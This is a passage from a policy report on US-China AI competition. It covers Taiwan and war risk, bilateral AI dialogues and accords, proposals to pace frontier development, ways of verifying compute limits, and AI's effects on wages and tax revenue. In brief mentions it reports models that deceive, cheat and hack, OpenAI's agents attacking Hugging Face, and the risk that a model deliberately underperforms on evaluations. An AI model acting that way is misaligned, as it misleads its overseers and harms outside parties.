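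Washington lacked most of what MAIM requires. It could see only part of the programme, doubted that it could destroy it, and could not be confident of limiting the consequences without Soviet help. But Robert Johnson's main argument was that the United States could live with a nuclear China because the United States would remain much stronger. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence could not rely on that argument. The case also shows that a government can become alarmed about a threat long before it analyses it. In Kennedy's first two years, nobody in his government prepared a full study of what a Chinese bomb would mean.

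### Taiwan and the chances of war

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) is based on the idea that governments are more likely to use force when they believe second place is permanent, and less likely when they expect to recover. It proposes that the United States deter AI-fuelled conflict by making its AI industry more resilient. Attackers gain less from attacking a resilient industry, which lowers *r* in the formula above. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience alone could look threatening, because a country that is behind most fears an AI project that nobody can stop.

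Secrecy and speed raise the risk of war. A rival may assume the worst about a hidden project and, if the project is moving fast, have no time to check. A government that believed it had only weeks before its position became hopeless might accept a much higher risk of war than one that expected the contest to last decades.

The AI rivalry overlaps with an older dispute over Taiwan. Destroying or blockading TSMC's chip factories there would slow American AI far more than bombing data centres, because it would cut off the new chips that could otherwise replace losses within months. Chips already in use would keep running, so an attack on the factories would work best well before anyone was close to superintelligence, when the evidence of danger would also be weakest.

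Such an attack would also badly hurt China, since its AI companies do much of their work on American chips made in Taiwan. This gives Beijing a reason for restraint, but Washington and Beijing are both weakening it. American export controls reduce the number of chips China would lose, and Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency is meant to make the loss bearable. New chip factories in the United States would make Taiwan a less valuable target, though they might also make Washington less willing to defend it.

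A war over Taiwan could begin without anyone deciding to attack an AI project, because Beijing claimed the island long before AI mattered. Kokotajlo lists such a war as one way Plan A could break down. It would also cut off most of America's supply of new AI chips, and Washington might respond by pooling its remaining chips for the kind of crash programme that Beijing has most reason to fear.

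## Agreements between rivals and how they could be checked

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but not to limit what either country builds. Employees and executives of the leading American AI companies have proposed slowing all frontier AI development. Any limit that included China would need verification, a way for each party to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

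### What the two governments have written down

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise did not require the United States to change its policy, which already called for a human decision, and neither country can inspect the other's command system to verify compliance.

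The Trump administration began its own talks in 2026. After Trump visited China in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. China's commerce ministry called these talks the first AI dialogue, although American and Chinese officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

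The most concrete results came from Xi's state visit to Washington later that month. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) includes an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet lists the same two commitments but uses the new official name for the technology, "super intelligence".

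| Commitment | China's written account | American written account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Yes | Yes |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September 2026) | Yes, on "AI" | Yes, on "SI" |
| Channel for incidents (September 2026) | Yes, for "AI incidents" | Yes, for "SI incidents" |
| Calling the technology "super intelligence" (September 2026) | No | Yes |
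| Human involvement in military decisions made with AI (November 2026) | No | No, only Bessent's remarks |

The difference in names could cause confusion, because an English-speaking official might read "SI incidents" as covering only superintelligence. Berkowitz says the larger gap is that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a New York-based company, so under Bessent's wording Washington might not have had to report the attack to Beijing.

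A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China's September list includes a promise that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

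### What officials said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, quotes no such agreement and does not mention one on military AI. It reports, as Xi's own view, that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

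Bessent's quotation above covers *any* military decision, but later in the same interview he spoke of launching no "major military operation" without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Under this narrower version, a drone could choose its own targets once a general had approved the campaign. Neither side has explained how the arrangement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

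Trump and Xi differ in public about how much control over AI they want. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, standing beside him, Xi called for AI that is always under human control. They differed again in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's phrase commits him to very little, but it fits China's effort to present itself as the responsible power. That effort includes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a 29-country body that Beijing launched in July without any major Western democracy.

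### Proposals to slow the frontier

More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter that made "pacing" a common word. They wrote that the world might need to buy time once AI automates AI research, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a slowdown. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

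Amodei went further in September. He proposed three steps and added that they need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves.
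3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that now worries him. He believes an extra year or two now would let researchers study models that can deceive, cheat and hack before much stronger ones arrive.

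That month, Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council that countries start with something they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system.

In his November sequel, Amodei outlined American legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, resident evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without trying to argue for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

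The White House accord of 29 September is much weaker. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: a company's own controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The outside auditor would determine whether a company's controls work as the company intends. This is useful for safety, but a competitor could not learn from it how fast the company is advancing.

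### Whether slowing down helps China or the market leaders

Amodei accepted part of the security objection when he announced Anthropic's slowdown, warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Bessent argues that a technological lead is America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

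The objection is strong against an American slowdown alone, but much weaker if China joins and each country can check the other's compliance. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that the two countries will reach such an agreement soon. She told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared how much AI matters to their competition.

Other critics worry about who profits. Roytburg points out that extensive testing, verification and a coordinated pace are easiest for a few well-funded companies to provide. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that concentrated control was a bigger risk than powerful AI. His company distributes open models, so he has an interest too. Karpf objects to letting the industry's leader set the rules but agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more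 dangerous, and wants regulation to change the companies' incentives.

Amodei gives these critics some support by promising that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That may reassure American investors and officials, but to a smaller company or to Beijing it sounds like an offer to freeze the current ranking, with Anthropic and the United States on top. In the Roussel model, a laggard may refuse such a pause unless it fears catastrophe enough.

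Export controls make this problem worse, since Amodei would keep them and looser controls were among Xi's main requests at the September summit. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened them again, extending them to chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. At the Security Council, Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". One possible bargain would give China more chips in return for inspections of where they go, but neither government has proposed it publicly.

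### Counting chips and watching power

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative inventions, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. They could verify some with existing hardware, but others would require major investment in new equipment.

Most methods of checking an agreement begin with compute. A training run of 10^26 operations, the size above which California's law on frontier developers applies, would take about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips 100 days. Each H100, which dates from 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, or about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the run would draw about 40 megawatts.

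*Chip counts* would show how much AI a country could train. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so counting chips as they leave its factories could work now. Tracking them after that is harder. If an eight-chip server costs about $300,000, the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro smuggling case held about 67,000 chips, enough to complete the training run above in about six weeks. A count at TSMC would also miss any chips that Chinese factories make for Huawei. A full register would reveal companies' customers and expansion plans, and how many chips each country's armed forces and spy agencies had bought.

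*Satellites and power records* can find large data centres today without anyone's permission. Epoch AI already estimates the capacity of big American sites from building permits and pictures of their cooling equipment. A one-gigawatt site, which could hold about 700,000 H100 chips, is very hard to hide. A 40-megawatt site is easier to hide because many ordinary factories use as much electricity, and a government could place its chips inside one or underground. These methods expose few secrets beyond those rivals already collect. Their main weakness is that satellite images cannot show what a data centre is computing.

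### Going inside the data centre

Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips, check their serial numbers against a register and trace the cables. The cables matter because large training runs usually need very fast links between thousands of chips, while a model that answers customers' questions can run on much smaller groups. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would begin by testing frontier models and eventually try out audits and inspections of data centres. The paper also proposes a separate agreement on advanced chips.

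Inspections of data centres are technically possible now, but no agreement between the United States and China allows them. Inspectors could also miss a violation, because the same computers can run a banned experiment or a chatbot, and staff can swap the software before a visit. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) may take up only one or two terabytes, so a person could carry it out in a pocket. Inspectors with access to the computers might see trade secrets or copy the model. Even a walk round the building would show them where the power supply and cooling are most vulnerable, which matters to a country that fears sabotage.

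*Records stored on the chips* would cover the time between inspectors' visits. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model it is training. Inspectors would later collect a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show that every fingerprint came from a declared training run.

Random sampling lets inspectors look for an undeclared run by checking relatively few chips. If a fraction *f* of the chips hold evidence of the run, the chance that *n* sampled chips all miss it is (1 − *f*)^*n*. With *f* at 1 per cent, sampling 300 chips gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one with evidence, whether the country owns 100,000 chips or ten million. With *f* at 0.1 per cent, inspectors need about 3,000 chips for the same chance. The method depends on a good count of the country's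 chips, because chips missing from the register would never enter the sample.

The scheme would also expose less than an open inspection, because a fingerprint does not reveal the model. But it is not ready. Some current chips can prove which software they are running, but they were not designed to resist a government that owns them and can take them apart. Shavit's records would also have to work for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time producing attempts at a task, a process similar to serving customers.

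### Evaluators and whistleblowers

People can learn things that hardware does not record, such as a company's plans. The *resident evaluators* Amodei proposes would see unreleased models, internal experiments and arguments among the staff. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic show that a company can let outsiders in, and by November Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators. But resident evaluators can miss a second team working elsewhere, and they may grow too friendly with their hosts or depend on the company for their income. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where regulators sometimes station supervisors inside a bank, but those supervisors work for the state and have legal powers that private evaluators lack.

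Using resident evaluators exposes more secrets than any other method of verification. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders have to take METR's word for much of what it found at the company, which the Chinese government has little reason to do. China might send its own evaluators, but they would learn the research methods that Anthropic wants to protect. Resident evaluators could therefore reassure American companies about one another well before they could reassure the American and Chinese governments.

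*Whistleblowers* can reveal a project that nobody thought to inspect. The United Nations brief recommends protecting employees who speak up and warns that self-reporting by developers cannot replace outside oversight. California's law already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. An engineer in a secret Chinese programme would face far greater danger, so whistleblowing is likely to expose American cheating more often than Chinese. Whistleblowing also puts no limit on what a source may disclose.

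A secret project is more likely to be exposed by a whistleblower if more people work on it. Suppose each person has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of exposing the project in a given year. With 500 people, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995^500, or 92 per cent. With 50 people, it is 22 per cent. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project needs fewer people, so whistleblowing becomes less reliable at the time when governments would need it most.

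Combining several imperfect methods makes a violation more likely to be caught. If satellites had a 50 per cent chance of catching one, chip records 60 per cent and whistleblowers 40 per cent, and each failed independently, the combined chance would be 88 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because a clever cheat would look for one way to defeat all three.

Cheating would also have to be detected quickly. If an agreement holds both countries to half their full speed, a country that secretly works at full speed for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. That is as large as the lowest estimate of America's present lead over China. Annual inspections, which might be enough for missile silos, could come too late for AI.

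### Missiles that inspectors could recognise and germs they could not

An agreement is easiest to check when the forbidden activity looks unlike everything permitted. Suppose companies run 10,000 large computing jobs a year and one job breaks the rules. A test that wrongly flags one lawful job in 100 would produce about 100 false accusations, and the real violation could go unnoticed among them. If the test wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, there would be about one false accusation every ten years.

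The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned every American and Soviet ground-launched missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, so any such missile found after the deadline for destroying them was a violation. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991. The hardest site to check was a Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which assembled a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one. American inspectors lived beside the factory and used an X-ray machine to examine the second stage, where the two missiles differed. In return, Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah.

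The treaty was well verified while inspections lasted, but it collapsed within two decades of their scheduled end in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Moscow blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the extent of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the violation in 1992.

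The lack of inspections makes this an unequal comparison with the missile treaty, but inspections might not have been enough. When British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, yet their hosts had an innocent explanation for most of it. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is least likely to work when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology also runs through the whole economy. Inspectors must then look very closely at a great many places to tell the two uses apart.

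### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals would detect a secret project to build advanced AI. That would make an agreement restricting such projects easier to check, just as limits on missiles are easier to check than limits on biological weapons. They have a good case if the project resembles the crash programme they criticise. A government that gathered most of its country's compute into one effort would need enormous data centres and would have to take chips from companies whose customers would notice. Recruiting the best researchers into secret work would also leave traces.

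The companies now describe a different route, gradual recursive self-improvement, which runs on the same commercial chips as everything else. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development, so a data centre full of experiments is already normal. An agent writing code for an AI experiment uses the same chips and power as one writing code for a bank. They differ only in the content of their work, which is what companies most want to keep secret.

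Limits on AI training become harder to enforce as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a run that takes 29,000 chips now would take about 1,100 after three years. A limit that inspectors could enforce by looking for large sites would gradually stop working unless the governments kept lowering it.

Katzke and Futerman's claim therefore holds for a sudden, centralised project but mostly fails for automated research inside an ordinary company. Governments could narrow the gap by, for example, allowing most data centres to run only models from an approved list. Running any other model would then be a violation, so inspectors could look for a forbidden file without having to judge a researcher's purpose. Approved models could still do theoretical research, but testing their ideas would usually mean training new models, which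 the rule would confine to a few closely watched sites. The rule would burden universities and small companies that train their own models, and it would give critics of the established AI companies a stronger case.

Amodei's speed limit would be harder to check than a list of approved models. Evaluators could test each new model and compare it with the last, but they would have to be sure that the company had shown them its best model and that the model was not deliberately doing badly on the tests.

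### When inspections help an attacker

A state may refuse inspections even if it intends to keep its promise. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that it helps the other side win a war. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both. Governments have reason to worry that inspections will be used for spying. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

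AI chips have already raised the same suspicion. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed that exported chips report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A chip that reports to Washington might well be able to do more than Beijing had agreed to, and Chinese engineers would have to trust hardware designed by a rival. Washington would have the same problem with chips designed in China.

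Equipment that both countries built and tested together would be easier to accept. The Votkinsk inspectors X-rayed only the part of the missile they needed to check, which showed that an inspection instrument can be limited to a narrow purpose. In the 1990s American and Russian scientists tried to go further, with devices that would measure a nuclear warhead but display only a green or a red light. A similar device for AI might confirm that a data centre had run only its declared work, without revealing the work itself.

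The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the American government use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and start preparing verification measures. It also wants national AI institutes in other countries to help build the technical capacity for verification. Past work on nuclear warheads suggests that this preparation would need to begin early. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency spent six years, from 1996 to 2002, on devices for checking warheads, but never used them to verify a treaty. At the rate METR currently measures, the length of task that AI models can complete would double twenty times in six years.

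## What human-level AI could do to wages and public revenue

AI will change the economies of the United States and China whether or not the two countries agree on limits. Human-level AI could replace much of the paid work that both governments tax, though the US government depends on those taxes much more than China's does.

### Jobs as sets of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a set of tasks. A bookkeeper reads invoices, enters figures, checks for errors and calls customers who have not paid. If a machine takes over some of these tasks, the bookkeeper can serve more clients and may earn more. If it takes over all of them, no employer has a reason to pay the bookkeeper more than the machine costs.

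Suppose a person's eight-hour day costs an employer $320, and AI can do the same work for $5. If AI can do only 90 per cent of it, the employer pays $4.50 for the AI and $32 for 48 minutes of human time, or about $37 in total. Whether workers gain depends on how much more of the work customers buy at the lower price. If they buy 20 times as much, employers need twice as many human hours, and pay should rise. If they buy three times as much, 70 per cent of the hours disappear. Once AI can do the last 48 minutes too, an employer would pay a person no more than $5 for the day's work, or 63 cents an hour. The American federal minimum wage is $7.25, so the person would probably lose the job.

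Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that the economy needs some of every task. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do and *K* the amount of capital (machines, buildings and compute) per worker. With the values they use in their simulations for how easily one task can replace another, output *Y* and the wage *w* are

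*Y* = 1/[Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²] and *w* = [(1 − Φ)*Y*]²,

in units where a worker without any machines produces 1. With *K* at 4:

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 97% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

Wages rise at first because machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, then fall because the same number of workers crowd into fewer tasks. At 80 per cent, people have no advantage left and earn what a unit of capital earns. Korinek and Suh start their simulations close to the 60 per cent row, near the wage peak, but they chose that starting point to match today's labour share and did not measure it.

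New investment can postpone the fall. If capital doubles while automation goes from 60 to 70 per cent, the wage rises to 3.9 instead of falling to 2.0. But once machines can do everything, the wage is 1 however much capital there is. The outcome therefore depends on whether investment keeps up with automation, and on whether any tasks remain that only people can do:

| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
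|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grow with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before the end |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The 5- and 20-year figures come from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The last scenario is probably the closest to human-level AI without good robots, since AI would quickly take over office work while people still did the plumbing and nursing.

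### Reasons pay might hold up

The most optimistic result comes from *We Won't be Missed* (2025) by Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He too expects pay to settle at or below the cost of the compute needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income to fall towards zero. But he finds that total wages never drop below their level before human-level AI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and earn their old wages.

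Restrepo's result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse because it does not guarantee that wages stay at today's level. His earlier economy has workers but no compute or other capital, like the top row of the table, where the wage is also 1. Workers today earn more than that because they use a great deal of capital. A zone without AI would have to compete with AI companies for buildings, land and energy, and Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if such resources are limited.

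Scarce compute offers workers better protection for a while. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10^22 operations a second for the world's AI compute in 2025. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18, so this compute would match only 10,000 to a million brains, while the world has some 3.5 billion workers. If compute doubled every year, matching the whole workforce would take 12 to 18 years. But AI already does some tasks with much less computing than a brain uses, so many jobs could go much sooner. The paper adds that seeing, moving and handling objects take a lot of computing, so people could keep physical work for longer.

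Customers may also prefer a person to a machine for some jobs. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything. Restrepo doubts that the preference is very strong. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

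Someone also has to check what AI produces. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect pay for easily measured tasks to fall towards the cost of compute, and income to move to people who can verify the results and accept liability for them. They warn that companies that stop hiring beginners will later run short of experts, because people learn to check work by doing that work themselves.

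### Jobs and pay so far

Employment of early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI may already be falling. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined payroll records covering millions of Americans. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to the least exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. Rising interest rates and cutbacks at technology companies could also have reduced employment over this period, but the pattern remained when the economists compared workers within the same firm.

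Broader studies found much smaller effects. The Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no discernible disruption to the American labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records. AI chatbots saved users about 3 per cent of their working time, but any effect on average earnings or hours was below 1 per cent. In May 2026, Axios reported further signs that the American labour market might be strengthening.

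Productivity gains vary with the work. In a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 per cent, and by much more for beginners. But the programmers METR studied in early 2025 worked more slowly with AI.

Employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in the United States in 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That share, under 5 per cent, may be too high. The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, pointed out in a Fortune commentary (2026) that many of the announcements came from companies that were in financial trouble or had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022. But layoff counts also leave out the jobs that companies never advertise, which matter most to people starting their careers.

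Most of this evidence predates the models of late 2026. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as design and data work, and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its own Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

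A rise of this size can change employers' decisions quickly. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $10 and checking it costs $50. An employer who tries the AI first, and hires the freelancer if it fails, saves money only if the AI succeeds more than 10 per cent of the time. At a 2.5 per cent success rate the average project costs $645, and at 41.3 per cent it costs $412.

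The 41 per cent score covers freelance projects, which come with a written brief and a finished product to judge. Most jobs also involve colleagues, changing instructions and responsibility for mistakes, so the score does not mean that AI can do 41 per cent of jobs. The index also does not measure how many freelancers have lost work. There is evidence of a sharp rise in what AI can do and of some harm to young workers, but not yet of a general fall in wages.

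### What Washington would lose

Taxes on work bring in about 70 per cent of American federal revenue. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026), the government collected $3,320 billion in the first seven months of the 2026 fiscal year, of which $2,228 billion, or 67 per cent, was income and payroll tax withheld mostly from pay. The share over a full year is slightly higher because April brings in large payments of other income tax.

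To calculate the cost of a fall in the labour share, we also need to know GDP. Lawder (2026), in *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit*, puts the 2026 deficit at 6.2 per cent of GDP. Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) puts it at $1.99 trillion, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. If workers receive 57 per cent of that, the withheld taxes take about 21 per cent of their income. Corporation tax and the remaining income taxes take roughly 9 per cent of all other income, judging by the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026).

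If the labour share fell by ten percentage points, $3.2 trillion a year would move from workers to owners. The government would lose about $670 billion in taxes on work and gain about $290 billion in taxes on capital. The net loss of $380 billion is 7 per cent of federal revenue and would raise the deficit from $2 trillion to nearly $2.4 trillion, before any extra help for people who had lost their jobs.

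Growth could make up for this. At these tax rates, an economy 8 per cent larger would produce as much revenue as before. In the model economy above, going from 60 to 65 per cent automation lowers the labour share by ten points and raises output by almost 10 per cent, so revenue stays roughly the same. At 80 per cent automation, however, revenue is about 15 per cent lower than at 60. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. At that rate, a 9 per cent tax on capital alone would match today's revenue in under four years. The budget is therefore most at risk if AI replaces many workers before it produces much growth.

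Published forecasts differ mainly in how many workers they predict AI will displace. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, find that rapid growth would raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion in 2030, even if labour's share of income fell. That is about a tenth of the deficit forecast for that year, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* simulates the displacement of 10 per cent of the workforce and concludes that higher corporate profits would not fully replace the lost taxes. Revenue would fall most if well-paid jobs were lost, because those workers pay the most tax.

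The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, is less worried. It predicts that displaced workers will find new occupations, as they did after earlier changes in technology, and calculates that the labour share would have to fall from 57 to 52 per cent in a single year before revenue fell (ITIF, 2026). The tax rates above give a similar result, since 4 per cent growth would offset a five-point fall. But the government's costs also grow each year, so steady revenue would still leave it worse off.

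### What Beijing would lose

China taxes work much less. Its finance ministry reported general revenue of 22 trillion yuan for 2024, of which personal income tax supplied only 1.45 trillion. The two main taxes on goods and services, value-added tax and consumption tax, brought in 8.3 trillion. Social insurance contributions, which China counts separately, came to roughly 8.5 trillion. With these included, taxes on work make up about a third of the combined total.

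The same ten-point fall would move about 13.5 trillion yuan from workers to owners. Assuming that workers receive 52 per cent of GDP, income tax and social contributions take about 14 per cent of their income, and corporation tax takes about 6 per cent of the rest of GDP.

| Effect of a ten-point fall in the labour share | United States (federal) | China |
|---|---|---|
| Lost taxes on work | $670 billion | 1.9 trillion yuan |
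| Extra taxes on capital | $290 billion | 0.8 trillion yuan |
| Net loss | $380 billion | 1.1 trillion yuan |
| Net loss as a share of GDP | 1.2% | 0.8% |

China's apparent advantage depends on people continuing to spend. If workers would have spent 60 per cent of the lost income and its new owners spend only 20 per cent, household spending falls by 5.4 trillion yuan. Taxes on goods and services would then bring in about 0.8 trillion less, and the total loss would reach 1.4 per cent of GDP, slightly more than the American federal figure. (American states would lose sales tax in the same way.)

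State ownership gives Beijing another way to recover the money. If a quarter of the shifted income went to state enterprises, and the government took 30 per cent of that share as dividends, it would collect about 1 trillion yuan. But state enterprises and other state holdings contributed less than 0.7 trillion yuan to the government's separate budget for state capital in 2024, and companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are private.

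In both countries, the tax system would have to change as labour's share shrank. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the maximum share of output that a government can raise by taxing work approaches zero as capital's share approaches one. They recommend moving to consumption taxes first, and taxing AI capital directly only if AI systems come to use most resources for purposes other than human consumption.

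### Stability as part of the competition

Anthropic's May 2026 paper lists "resilience" as one of four fronts in the competition with China, alongside model quality, adoption at home and sales abroad. It defines resilience as sustaining political stability through the economic transition, and calls instability a vulnerability. It gives no evidence for this and does not discuss the subject further.

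The American government has little money to spare. In the first ten months of the 2026 fiscal year it spent $931 billion on net interest and $804 billion on defence, according to the U.S. Treasury. Even if AI produces a surge in productivity, aid for displaced workers could use up much of the fiscal gain. Estimates by the Yale Budget Lab, which Axios reported in May, put federal debt in 2035 at 118 per cent of GDP without a surge, 108 per cent with one, and 112 per cent if the government also has to support many displaced workers. Martha Gimbel, who runs the lab, told Fortune (2026) that AI was unlikely to be a "free, infinite money tree".

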